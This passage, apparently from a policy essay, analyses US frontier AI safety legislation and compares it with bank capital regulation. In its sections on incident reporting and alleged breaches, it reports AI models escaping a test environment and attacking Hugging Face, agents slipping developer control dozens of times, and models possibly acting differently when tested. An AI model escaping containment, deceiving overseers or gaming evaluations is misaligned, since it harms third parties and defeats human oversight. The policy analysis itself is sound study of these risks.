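An American bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have outsiders judge such decisions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees that day and had taken no further action as of early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that no AI bill that came out of committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. OpenAI supports parts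 of the FRONTIER Act, including the independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, published that month.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them every year. Large developers, classified by revenue and AI spending, would have to publish and comply with a framework. It would have to explain how the developer sets its risk thresholds, tests models against them, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects its files. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says frameworks must meet the federal minimums. However, the bill's list of required framework contents doesn't mention those minimums, and its penalties are tied to that list, so the sponsors should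 add a cross-reference.

Three kinds of outside check would follow.

| Check | Question | Timing | If the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit of large developers | Did the developer substantially follow its own framework? | Every year | Publication, and up to $1 million a day for each violation |
| Licensed verifier for the very largest developers | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? | At least every six months | Recommended corrections, publication and a report to the government |
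| Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | Does the model present an imminent catastrophic risk? | At any time | Suspension or restriction of the model |

The audit is the most familiar of the three. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, written for accountants, Jim Germer (2026) considers the bill a real step forward but warns that oversight starts too late without records made at the time. The warning is reasonable, because an auditor who arrives once a year can't easily reconstruct why a team dismissed a worrying result months earlier.

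A perfect audit also wouldn't fix a bad framework. If a developer's framework requires tests only for biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran them without learning anything about the model's hacking ability. The licensed verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, is responsible for checking for such gaps.

To get a licence, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications. The developer chooses a licensed verifier and must give it unredacted records. After each report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond. The verifier then has a week to assess whether the response is adequate, and the government receives that assessment within 30 days of the original report.

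The bill is less clear about what happens if the verifier's opinion is "no". It penalises a developer that fails to hire a verifier, denies it access or misses a report, but lists no penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close the gap. Until then, a developer could publish an unfavourable assessment and keep selling the model. By contrast, a bank needs its supervisor's approval before it can use an internal model to calculate its capital.

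The verifier has reasons both to be strict and to be lenient. The Under Secretary must revoke its licence if models it verified turn out to have had inadequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. That should encourage warnings. But a developer can switch to another verifier, and the verifier is immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct. The threat of losing its licence therefore has to be its main incentive to be strict.

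Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A LessWrong commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that the draft legislation this bill grew out of allowed 15 days, and that three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's files, loss of control over it, and deception by the model that undermines its developer's controls and materially raises the risk. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, mentions the recent case of an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

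### Emergency orders of 45 and 90 days

The emergency power begins with a provisional order, which the Secretary of Commerce can issue on a preliminary judgment and which lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

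To extend the restrictions, the Secretary must make a written finding based on the facts and issue a final order before the provisional order expires. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. Both kinds of order can cover development and internal use as well as sales. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, they also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid an order by copying the model under another name. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations can lead to prison.

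The bill defines "imminent" broadly. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in one of several listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now but doesn't require the disaster to be close. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly, since the section is about emergencies.

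Like the shutdown orders in Representative Lieu's bill, the power works as a backstop only if an official recognises the danger. The bill that creates the power also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary hesitates, no other federal official can act on that ground.

### Whether a verifier could weigh benefits against catastrophe

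The verifier's central question is whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation good enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A natural way to write this is:

**Expected benefit > probability of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe**

Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $10 billion over a year, and the main danger is an attack that kills 100,000 people. US agencies value a prevented death at somewhat more than $10 million when they assess regulations. At $10 million each, the attack would cost $1 trillion, so the model passes a cost-benefit test if its chance of causing the attack that year is below 1%. With weak safeguards the chance might be 3%, and the model would fail, but better safeguards might reduce it to 0.5%, and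 the model would pass. A compute cap can't take this difference in safeguards into account.

The probability is hard to estimate because nobody has a record of AI-assisted attacks on that scale. One careful expert might reasonably choose 0.1% and another 3%, and the two would reach opposite verdicts on the same test results.

A verifier who took the risk of extinction seriously would have an even harder time. At the same $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so a model with $10 billion in benefits would fail if it raised the chance of extinction by more than about one in eight million. No evaluation can measure a probability that small. The verdict would therefore depend on whether the verifier considered extinction realistic, which is largely a matter of worldview.

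The definition also doesn't specify what to compare the model with when measuring its benefits. If a rival already sells something nearly as good, most of the $10 billion would arrive without the new model, and its own contribution might be only $1 billion. The highest acceptable chance of the attack would then fall from 1% to 0.1%. Under the definition, benefits of every size count, but harms count only if a single incident could pass the bill's thresholds for deaths or damage, so a thousand separate frauds of $5 million each would be left out.

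The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the benefits double, so does the acceptable chance of catastrophe. Under capital rules, by contrast, a bank can't lower the risk weight on a loan by showing that the loan is very profitable or that the borrower will do a lot of good with the money. Drug regulators do weigh benefits against risks, but they have clinical trials that measure both in the same patients. Those patients also agree to take the drug, whereas the possible victims of a pathogen haven't agreed to the risk.

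A verifier could apply the standard in clear cases, passing a useful model with no dangerous abilities and failing one that gives strangers working instructions for a pathogen. It could also make comparative judgments in between, such as whether a stronger filter would remove a lot of risk with little effect on ordinary users. But it could not honestly certify that a capable borderline model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In practice, verifiers would probably rely on the benchmarks in their licensed plans, and the Under Secretary would set the real standard by approving those plans. That might work reasonably well, but Congress would have left the hardest decision to an official and a set of contractors.

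### One capability tier, from threat to safeguard

The benchmarks in such a plan would probably resemble those developers already use. OpenAI's tier for hacking ability is a good example because the company had to apply it in a doubtful case. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the tiers, and its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, which later models have surpassed.

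Serious cyberattacks take skilled people, who are scarce. If a model could do their work, a small criminal group could attack many more targets at once. OpenAI's framework covers only severe harms, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That cut-off is a choice, and it is far higher than the $1 billion in the FRONTIER Act. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the bill but fall outside OpenAI's framework, and a verifier would have to notice the difference.

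The threshold is qualitative. A model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. It might do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Competent engineers could disagree about which company networks are "reasonably hardened".

OpenAI used three kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model had to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The second kind gave it real web applications with known flaws to exploit. The third, the cyber range, had it carry out a full attack in a mock network. Each leaves something out. A mock network, for example, is usually smaller and tidier than a real one, and it may have no security team trying to remove the intruder. The testers also decide which tools the model gets and how many attempts it may make, and more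 attempts generally mean a higher score.

GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of the cyber range scenarios. This result was not conclusive, because OpenAI regards strong results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for the High tier. The company concluded that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. With the same results, a less cautious company could have waited for proof.

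The safeguards included training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, automatically monitoring conversations and acting against suspicious accounts. Security professionals could verify their identity to get broader access, which is sensible because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

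This shows the detailed approach at its best. The response fitted the specific danger, ordinary programmers could keep using the model, and uncertainty led to more protection. But the result depended on judgments by people at the company that wanted to sell the model, and no fixed numerical limit prevented them from deciding differently.

### Evaluations and a bank's internal models

Banks that use internal models make similar judgments, but regulators give them fewer to make. Under Basel's advanced method, a bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, the amount the borrower would owe at default, and the share of that amount the bank would lose. The Basel Committee's formula turns these estimates into a capital requirement meant to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand.

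Small changes in a bank's estimates can noticeably change how much capital it must hold. Take a typical corporate loan of 100 on which the bank expects to lose 45% after a default. If it puts the probability of default at 1%, the formula gives a risk weight of about 92%, and the 8% rule requires capital of 7.4. If the bank is more optimistic and puts the probability at 0.5%, the weight falls to about 70% and the required capital to 5.6, a quarter less.

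| Judgment in OpenAI's cyber tier | Nearest equivalent in a bank's model | Who decides in banking |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms are severe enough to count | What counts as a default | Mainly regulators: typically 90 days overdue |
| Which tests stand in for real attacks | Which past loans to estimate from | The bank, using at least five years of data |
| How hard testers push the model | The estimated probability of default | The bank, but for companies no lower than 0.05% |
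| What score puts a model in the High tier | How estimates turn into required capital | Regulators, through the formula |
| Whether the safeguards are good enough | How much of a bad loan the bank would recover | The bank for some borrowers, regulators for others |

OpenAI makes the decision in every row. A bank supplies estimates, but it does not define failure or write the formula that determines its own requirement. The EU's Code leaves most of the decisions to the developer but requires it to explain its choices and show them to the AI Office. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary make some of the decisions through the minimum requirements, and would have a verifier examine the rest.

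Bank supervisors also have a better way to catch mistaken risk estimates than AI regulators do. If a bank has 10,000 similar loans and predicts that 1% will default each year, it expects about 100 defaults. If 180 default, either the model is too optimistic or the year was unusually bad, and supervisors can tell which after a few more years. Nobody can check a one-in-a-thousand estimate of an AI catastrophe this way, because years without a disaster would be consistent with both that estimate and one ten times higher.

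Evaluations have one advantage over bank models, though. A supervisor can't lend to the same borrower again under the same conditions to see what happens, but an outside evaluator can run the same model through the same test a hundred times, or give it a harder one. The evaluator can therefore check the middle rows of the table quite well, even though nobody can check the step from test scores to real-world harm. (This assumes that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test, which is a problem of gaming.)

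The Basel Committee faced a similar problem with loans to large companies and other banks. These borrowers default so rarely that banks had too little data to estimate losses reliably. In 2017 the Committee stopped banks from using their own estimates of losses after default for such borrowers and substituted standard figures. Banks could still estimate the probability of default, subject to the 0.05% floor. Data on AI catastrophes are far scarcer. Under an equivalent arrangement for AI, developers would measure what their models can do, outsiders would repeat the tests, and regulators would decide which harms count, where each tier begins and what minimum safeguards each tier requires.

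## The case for making developers publish a safety framework and follow it

Legislators who don't trust themselves to set a compute limit or agree on a set of tests can instead pass a publish-and-follow law. The law specifies a harm, each developer writes and publishes its own method for preventing it, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its published method. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since 2025. Under these laws, developers don't have to justify their method to an official, unlike signatories of the EU's Code of Practice.

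Developers understand their models better than legislators do, and safety methods change so quickly that a testing protocol written into a statute might soon require the wrong tests. The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but no frontier AI law penalised them for ignoring what they had written. A law requiring developers to publish a framework and follow it makes those promises legally binding, and adds little work for a company that already intended to keep them. Such a law is also manageable for courts, because a judge can compare what a company wrote with what it did without deciding how dangerous the model is. Once frameworks are public, legislators can see which parts work and later require all developers to adopt them.

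### Rules, standards and who writes them

Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* supplies much of the theory. For Kaplow, the difference between a rule and a standard is when the law gets its content. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers settle the content before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. Rules cost more to write, since somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to use, since every driver has to guess what a court would think and the court has to think it through in each case. This gives a simple test:

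**A rule is worth writing when: number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule**

Suppose, using invented figures, that a detailed testing protocol for AI models costs $10 million more to write than a sentence requiring "reasonable" testing, and saves developers and courts $100,000 per model. The protocol pays for itself after 100 models. If companies release 30 covered models a year, reaching 100 takes more than three years, and the protocol would probably need rewriting before then. Speed limits easily recover the cost of writing them because millions of people drive every day and cars change slowly.

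Kaplow also distinguishes the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complicated law. Basel's formula for corporate loans is a complicated rule and the 3% leverage ratio is a simple one, but regulators wrote both in advance. The bank debate is therefore mostly about how complicated the rules should be. Legislators regulating AI must first decide whether anyone knows enough to write the rules.

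Publish-and-follow laws avoid that question by having the developer write the framework. Because the framework exists before the developer acts, a court can apply it like a rule, but the legislature doesn't have to research what it should contain. The obvious drawback is that the company writes the rule that binds it.

### When to move from principles to specific rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to frontier AI. It uses "principle" to mean a broad requirement, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". A rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a specified protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would serve its goal.

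They advise starting mainly with principles, having regulators and outside parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently building up the government's expertise. They expect the law to become more rule-based over time. The right level of detail can differ between requirements, so some could be rules from the start. A deadline for reporting accidents, such as 72 hours, is a good candidate because setting one doesn't require a mature science of AI safety.

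Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind this advice. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Finally, they assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules.

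These assumptions also suggest when rules should become more specific. For example, if evaluators agreed on a reliable way to measure whether a model helps people make pathogens, a regulator with competent staff could require that test, while still leaving developers to work out how to prevent loss of control, where methods are less settled. Schuett and colleagues want close oversight of developers from the start, even before such tests exist, because of the assumption about incentives.

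The state laws follow only part of this advice. They provide little of the oversight and contain no binding principle. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" catastrophic risk and then to do what it described, but no clause requires the resulting risk to be acceptable. New York came closer. The bill its legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is a standard in Kaplow's sense. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and announced an agreement with legislators to amend it. The amended Act drops the ban and closely follows California's law, leaving developers to write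 the specifics.

British bank supervision before 2008 shows what can happen when principles come without close oversight. The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, had eleven broad principles, including that a firm must have "adequate risk management systems", and in 2007 it announced that it would rely more on them and less on detailed rules. That September depositors ran on Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. The regulator's own review found that it had assigned too few people to supervise the bank and had not challenged the bank's management enough. Hector Sants, the regulator's chief executive, said in 2009 that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". But the detailed rules failed too. Northern Rock met its capital requirements, which had fallen a few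 months before the run when the regulator approved the bank's use of internal models. British supervisors could at least punish a bank for having inadequate systems, whereas a state that enforces a publish-and-follow law has to show that the developer departed from its own document.

### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

The three laws share most of their text. Each applies its main duties to developers that exceed a revenue cut-off and train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They define catastrophic risk with the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act.

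California's law, available in full in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including the thresholds a developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model files and the risks of using models internally. With each new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about any of this unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and it protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations.

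| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a large developer must publish | Framework; risk summary with each new model; any material change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | The same, with the framework described "in detail" | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of it |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe it happened |
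| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

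The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, to administer the law. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting and publication requirements. New York could add some specific rules this way without a new statute, roughly as Schuett and colleagues recommend, but the Act does not clearly let the office decide how safe a model must be.

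Illinois is the first state to require an audit, report Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to state regulation of AI developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, gets access to unredacted material, and examines both compliance and the company's internal controls. The audit, like the FRONTIER Act's annual one, can't fix a poor framework.

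All three states can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, which distinguishes these laws from simple disclosure rules. The fines are low. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that counts as large. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least 15 times higher. The enforcement section of California's law also provides only for fines, so a court order to stop a dangerous practice would have to rest on another law.

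### Alleged breaches so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's safety framework with the company's account of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. According to Fortune (2026), the group alleged that the High rating also required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

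OpenAI denied this, though it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In its report on the model, OpenAI interpreted the framework more narrowly, as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model had both High hacking ability and the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI may well have meant that from the start, but it published the clarification alongside the model in dispute. A rule is much less useful if its author can decide what it meant when it first applies. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no similar rule for safety frameworks, and adding one would give developers a reason to write clearly.

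The second test, in July 2026, was far more serious. OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Fortune reported that month that some experts again asked whether OpenAI had put its promised safeguards against misalignment in place, this time for models it used internally.

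It isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of or tampering with a model's files and loss of control of a model, count only if someone is hurt. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, but the attack on Hugging Face came nowhere near the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model's use of "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The models did get past OpenAI's controls, but the company could argue that breaking through a barrier isn't deception. New York and Illinois copied these definitions, so their shorter reporting deadlines wouldn't help. The FRONTIER Act would help, because its definitions cover loss of control even when no one is hurt.

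The deadlines also start only when the developer knows of an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly will have less to report. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, notes that by OpenAI's own account it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. In August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked that SB 53 require developers to monitor models for this sort of behaviour during training and evaluation. OpenAI had lobbied against the law in 2025, and an expert quoted by Fortune suggested that tougher requirements might also protect its lead over competitors. That may be true, but the amendment would still be sensible.

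California sued OpenAI under its older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance rather than under SB 53, although the suit accuses the company of failing to follow its own policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for fines of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the surrender of profits, and court orders to end the alleged practices. The orders probably matter more than the fines. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. SB 53 may have allowed the company not to disclose most of the others if nobody was hurt in them.

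### Weak frameworks and loosened ones

The main weakness of a publish-and-follow law is that a developer can comply fully with a bad framework. Suppose one company promises 500 hours of outside testing before each release and does 450, while a rival promises "appropriate" testing and does 20. The first company has broken the law, but the rival has probably complied. Companies that commit to less are less likely to be fined, so the law may push careful companies towards vaguer language.

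A developer can also weaken a strong framework when it becomes inconvenient. California requires it to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but lets it act on the change immediately. A company could loosen a testing requirement on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. The report it publishes with the model would have to describe the steps it took under the framework, which might reveal the change sooner. But the change can take effect whether or not anyone accepts the justification. Requiring 30 days' notice before a change takes effect, except for changes that add protection, would close much of this gap.

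Developers sometimes make significant changes to their frameworks. In April 2025, before any of these laws existed, OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework's tracked dangers, saying its usage policies and rules for model behaviour were a better place to deal with it.

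Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a unilateral commitment it had made in 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had said it would stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't adequate. Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if it stopped while less careful competitors carried on, and that one company couldn't achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the commitment with regular public reports on risk and a published set of safety goals.

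Anthropic had also written a separate document to comply with SB 53 and described the scaling policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore keep its most ambitious promises in a document the state may be unable to enforce, and put more modest ones in the framework that carries legal liability.

The reasons OpenAI and Anthropic gave have some merit. A company that promises to be much more careful than its rivals is at a greater disadvantage when they speed up. But publish-and-follow laws are badly designed to solve this problem, because they hold each company to its own promise and do nothing about the differences between those promises. If the law set a common minimum, a developer could keep to it without worrying that a rival would gain by doing less.

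Supporters' first reply is that the public can scrutinize companies, and the GPT-5.3-Codex episode partly supports this. A small outside group could identify a possible breach within days because both documents were public. Customers, journalists and employees can likewise spot when a company weakens its framework, and they can challenge the specific reasons it is required to give. But outsiders can scrutinize only what the company publishes, and a framework that was vague from the start leaves them little to compare.

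Requiring frameworks to cover certain subjects also helps. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee strengthened the SB 53 bill by requiring frameworks to address capability thresholds, so a developer can't leave them out, though it can still set them wherever it likes. The federal minimum requirements proposed in the FRONTIER Act would go further by letting an official decide what is good enough.

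A better reply is that developers must also obey other laws. SB 53 states that its duties are additional to those under other laws, so following a weak framework is no defence against a claim of public nuisance. California's lawsuit relies on public nuisance law, which is older and broader than SB 53. In Kaplow's terms, it is a general standard that can prohibit conduct the company's own rule permits. But this protection is slow, and in this case it came only after an attack.

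### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, starting a public argument about how much power the government should have to enforce a developer's promises. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would override the three state laws for frontier AI and bring in outside evaluators, but they differ in who controls the evaluators and in what the government can do when it disagrees with a developer.

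Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, writes that they would register with the Commerce Department and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI objected that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The ban on result-based payment wouldn't prevent this, since a developer could hire a more lenient evaluator the next year. A licence wouldn't remove the temptation to go easy on developers either, but an evaluator who did so could lose it.

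Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. This is the draft's most damaging part if Schuett and colleagues are right. They recommend starting with broad principles because regulators don't yet know enough to write good rules, and they want regulators to learn. The draft would keep the broad approach but stop the department from using what it learned. With the state laws gone, only Congress could tighten the requirements.

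To block a model, the department would have to petition a federal court and prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the draft could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

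There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because an official who can switch off a company's main product can also use that power to punish a company the government dislikes. Hashim attributes the draft partly to Anthropic's experience of being targeted by the executive branch. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. But a law can protect companies from abuse without making the government win a full case before it acts. The FRONTIER Act's short provisional orders take effect before the developer's hearing. Having a judge issue a similar order, and requiring the judge to weigh the harm on both sides, would keep more of the protection that Anthropic wants.

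Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research. After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other objections, but Anthropic did not commit to licences for evaluators or a government power to set standards.

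## When simple rules do better than detailed ones, and whether frontier AI fits

Supporters of compute limits, evaluations and published frameworks argue mostly from principle, because AI has no record of disasters that could show which approach works. Hundreds of banks have failed, so economists can check whether simple or detailed measures would have identified them. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a Bank of England speech, is the best-known attempt.

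Haldane and Madouros think bank regulators should rely more on simple rules, like the one a dog follows to catch a frisbee. The dog runs at whatever speed keeps the frisbee at a roughly constant angle in its view, without working out wind speed or spin. Their reason is that regulators face what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty rather than risk. Risk means the odds can be calculated, as in roulette. Nobody can calculate the odds of a financial crisis next year, so a rule that weights every factor by its estimated probability may do worse than one that ignores most of them.

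### Predicting which banks would fail

Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks worldwide that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. They counted a bank as failed if it went into resolution (an official process for dealing with a failing bank) or needed government intervention, and 37 did. The failed banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a gap that chance alone would rarely produce, but their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different. In a regression that included both ratios, only the leverage ratio helped predict failure.

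The ranking reversed among 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 had failed since 2007. A low risk-weighted ratio significantly predicted failure, but a low leverage ratio did not. In a regression with both ratios, a higher leverage ratio was even associated with more failures. This is because a bank's average risk weight is its leverage ratio divided by its risk-weighted ratio, so if two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio has the riskier assets. The risk weights evidently contained information about how risky these banks were.

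Haldane and Madouros suggest two explanations. US regulators already limited leverage, which may have pushed banks towards riskier assets. Or detailed measures may work better for small banks with ordinary loans, whose risks are easier to estimate.

To see whether detail helps with small banks, they used five common supervisory indicators: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. A model with all five fitted past failures well. To test prediction, they estimated several models on a random sample of banks and used them to predict failures among about 4,300 others, repeating this 10,000 times for each sample size. With samples of 100 banks, which would include only about five failures, the five-indicator model did worse than any single indicator, and worse even than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks and about fifty failures, it did better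 than that assumption but still worse than a model that used only liquidity.

The liquidity model's success is partly due to hindsight, because a regulator in 2006 would not have known which of the five indicators to keep.

### Measuring the risk of a portfolio

The remaining tests concern the models banks use to estimate how much they could lose on their investments. Haldane and Madouros first generated artificial daily returns from a formula in which big price swings tend to follow big ones. They then fitted simpler and more complicated versions of the formula to samples of different lengths, and checked how well each version forecast later swings. They also used real prices to compare simple averages of past movements with a more elaborate model, counting how often losses exceeded the level that, according to each model, they should exceed only 5% of the time.

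| Data | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial returns | Length of sample, from 20 to 250,000 days | Below about two years, a simple version beat even the true formula; the true formula did better only beyond about 400 years |
| Silver, wheat and hogs, monthly from 1890, with forecasts for 1970–2010 | Length of sample | Simple averages did clearly better with 20–30 years of data, and at least as well with 75 |
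| About 200 US shares, daily from 1973, with forecasts for 2005–2012 | Number of shares in the portfolio, from 2 to 100 | Similar results with two or three shares; the simple model pulled ahead as the number grew |

A portfolio of two shares has one correlation to estimate, while a portfolio of 100 has 4,950, which gives an elaborate model many more chances to mistake random variation for a pattern. Haldane and Madouros estimate that a large bank's lending and trading models could easily contain several million parameters (numbers that someone has to estimate or set), and that the bank might have less than five years of data for its trading models. They wanted regulators to remove internal models from the capital rules, return to broad standard risk weights, and treat the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted capital ratio more equally.

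### Bias and estimation error

It seems odd that a simple model could beat the true formula. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, explain it by splitting a model's prediction error into three parts:

**Prediction error = bias² + variance + noise**

Bias is how far off a method is on average. A rule that treats all corporate loans alike is biased because the loans aren't alike. Variance, or estimation error, is how much a method's answer changes with the sample of data it uses. Noise is the part of the error that no method could predict. Adding detail to a method usually reduces its bias but increases its variance. Using more data reduces only the variance.

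Suppose a bank has ten types of loan. Each year 1% of the loans default in five of the types and 3% in the other five, but nobody knows these figures. A detailed rule estimates each type's default rate from that type's defaults last year. A simple rule uses the average across all the loans, about 2%, for every type. The simple rule is off by about one percentage point for each type, a squared bias of 1. The detailed rule has no bias, but if the bank has only 100 loans of a type that defaults at 1%, then in more than a third of years none of them will default, and the rule will estimate their default risk as zero.

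| Loans of each type | Error of the detailed rule (variance only) | Error of the simple rule (bias² + variance) | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.90 | 1 + 0.39 = 1.39 | Simple |
| 100 | 1.95 | 1 + 0.20 = 1.20 | Simple |
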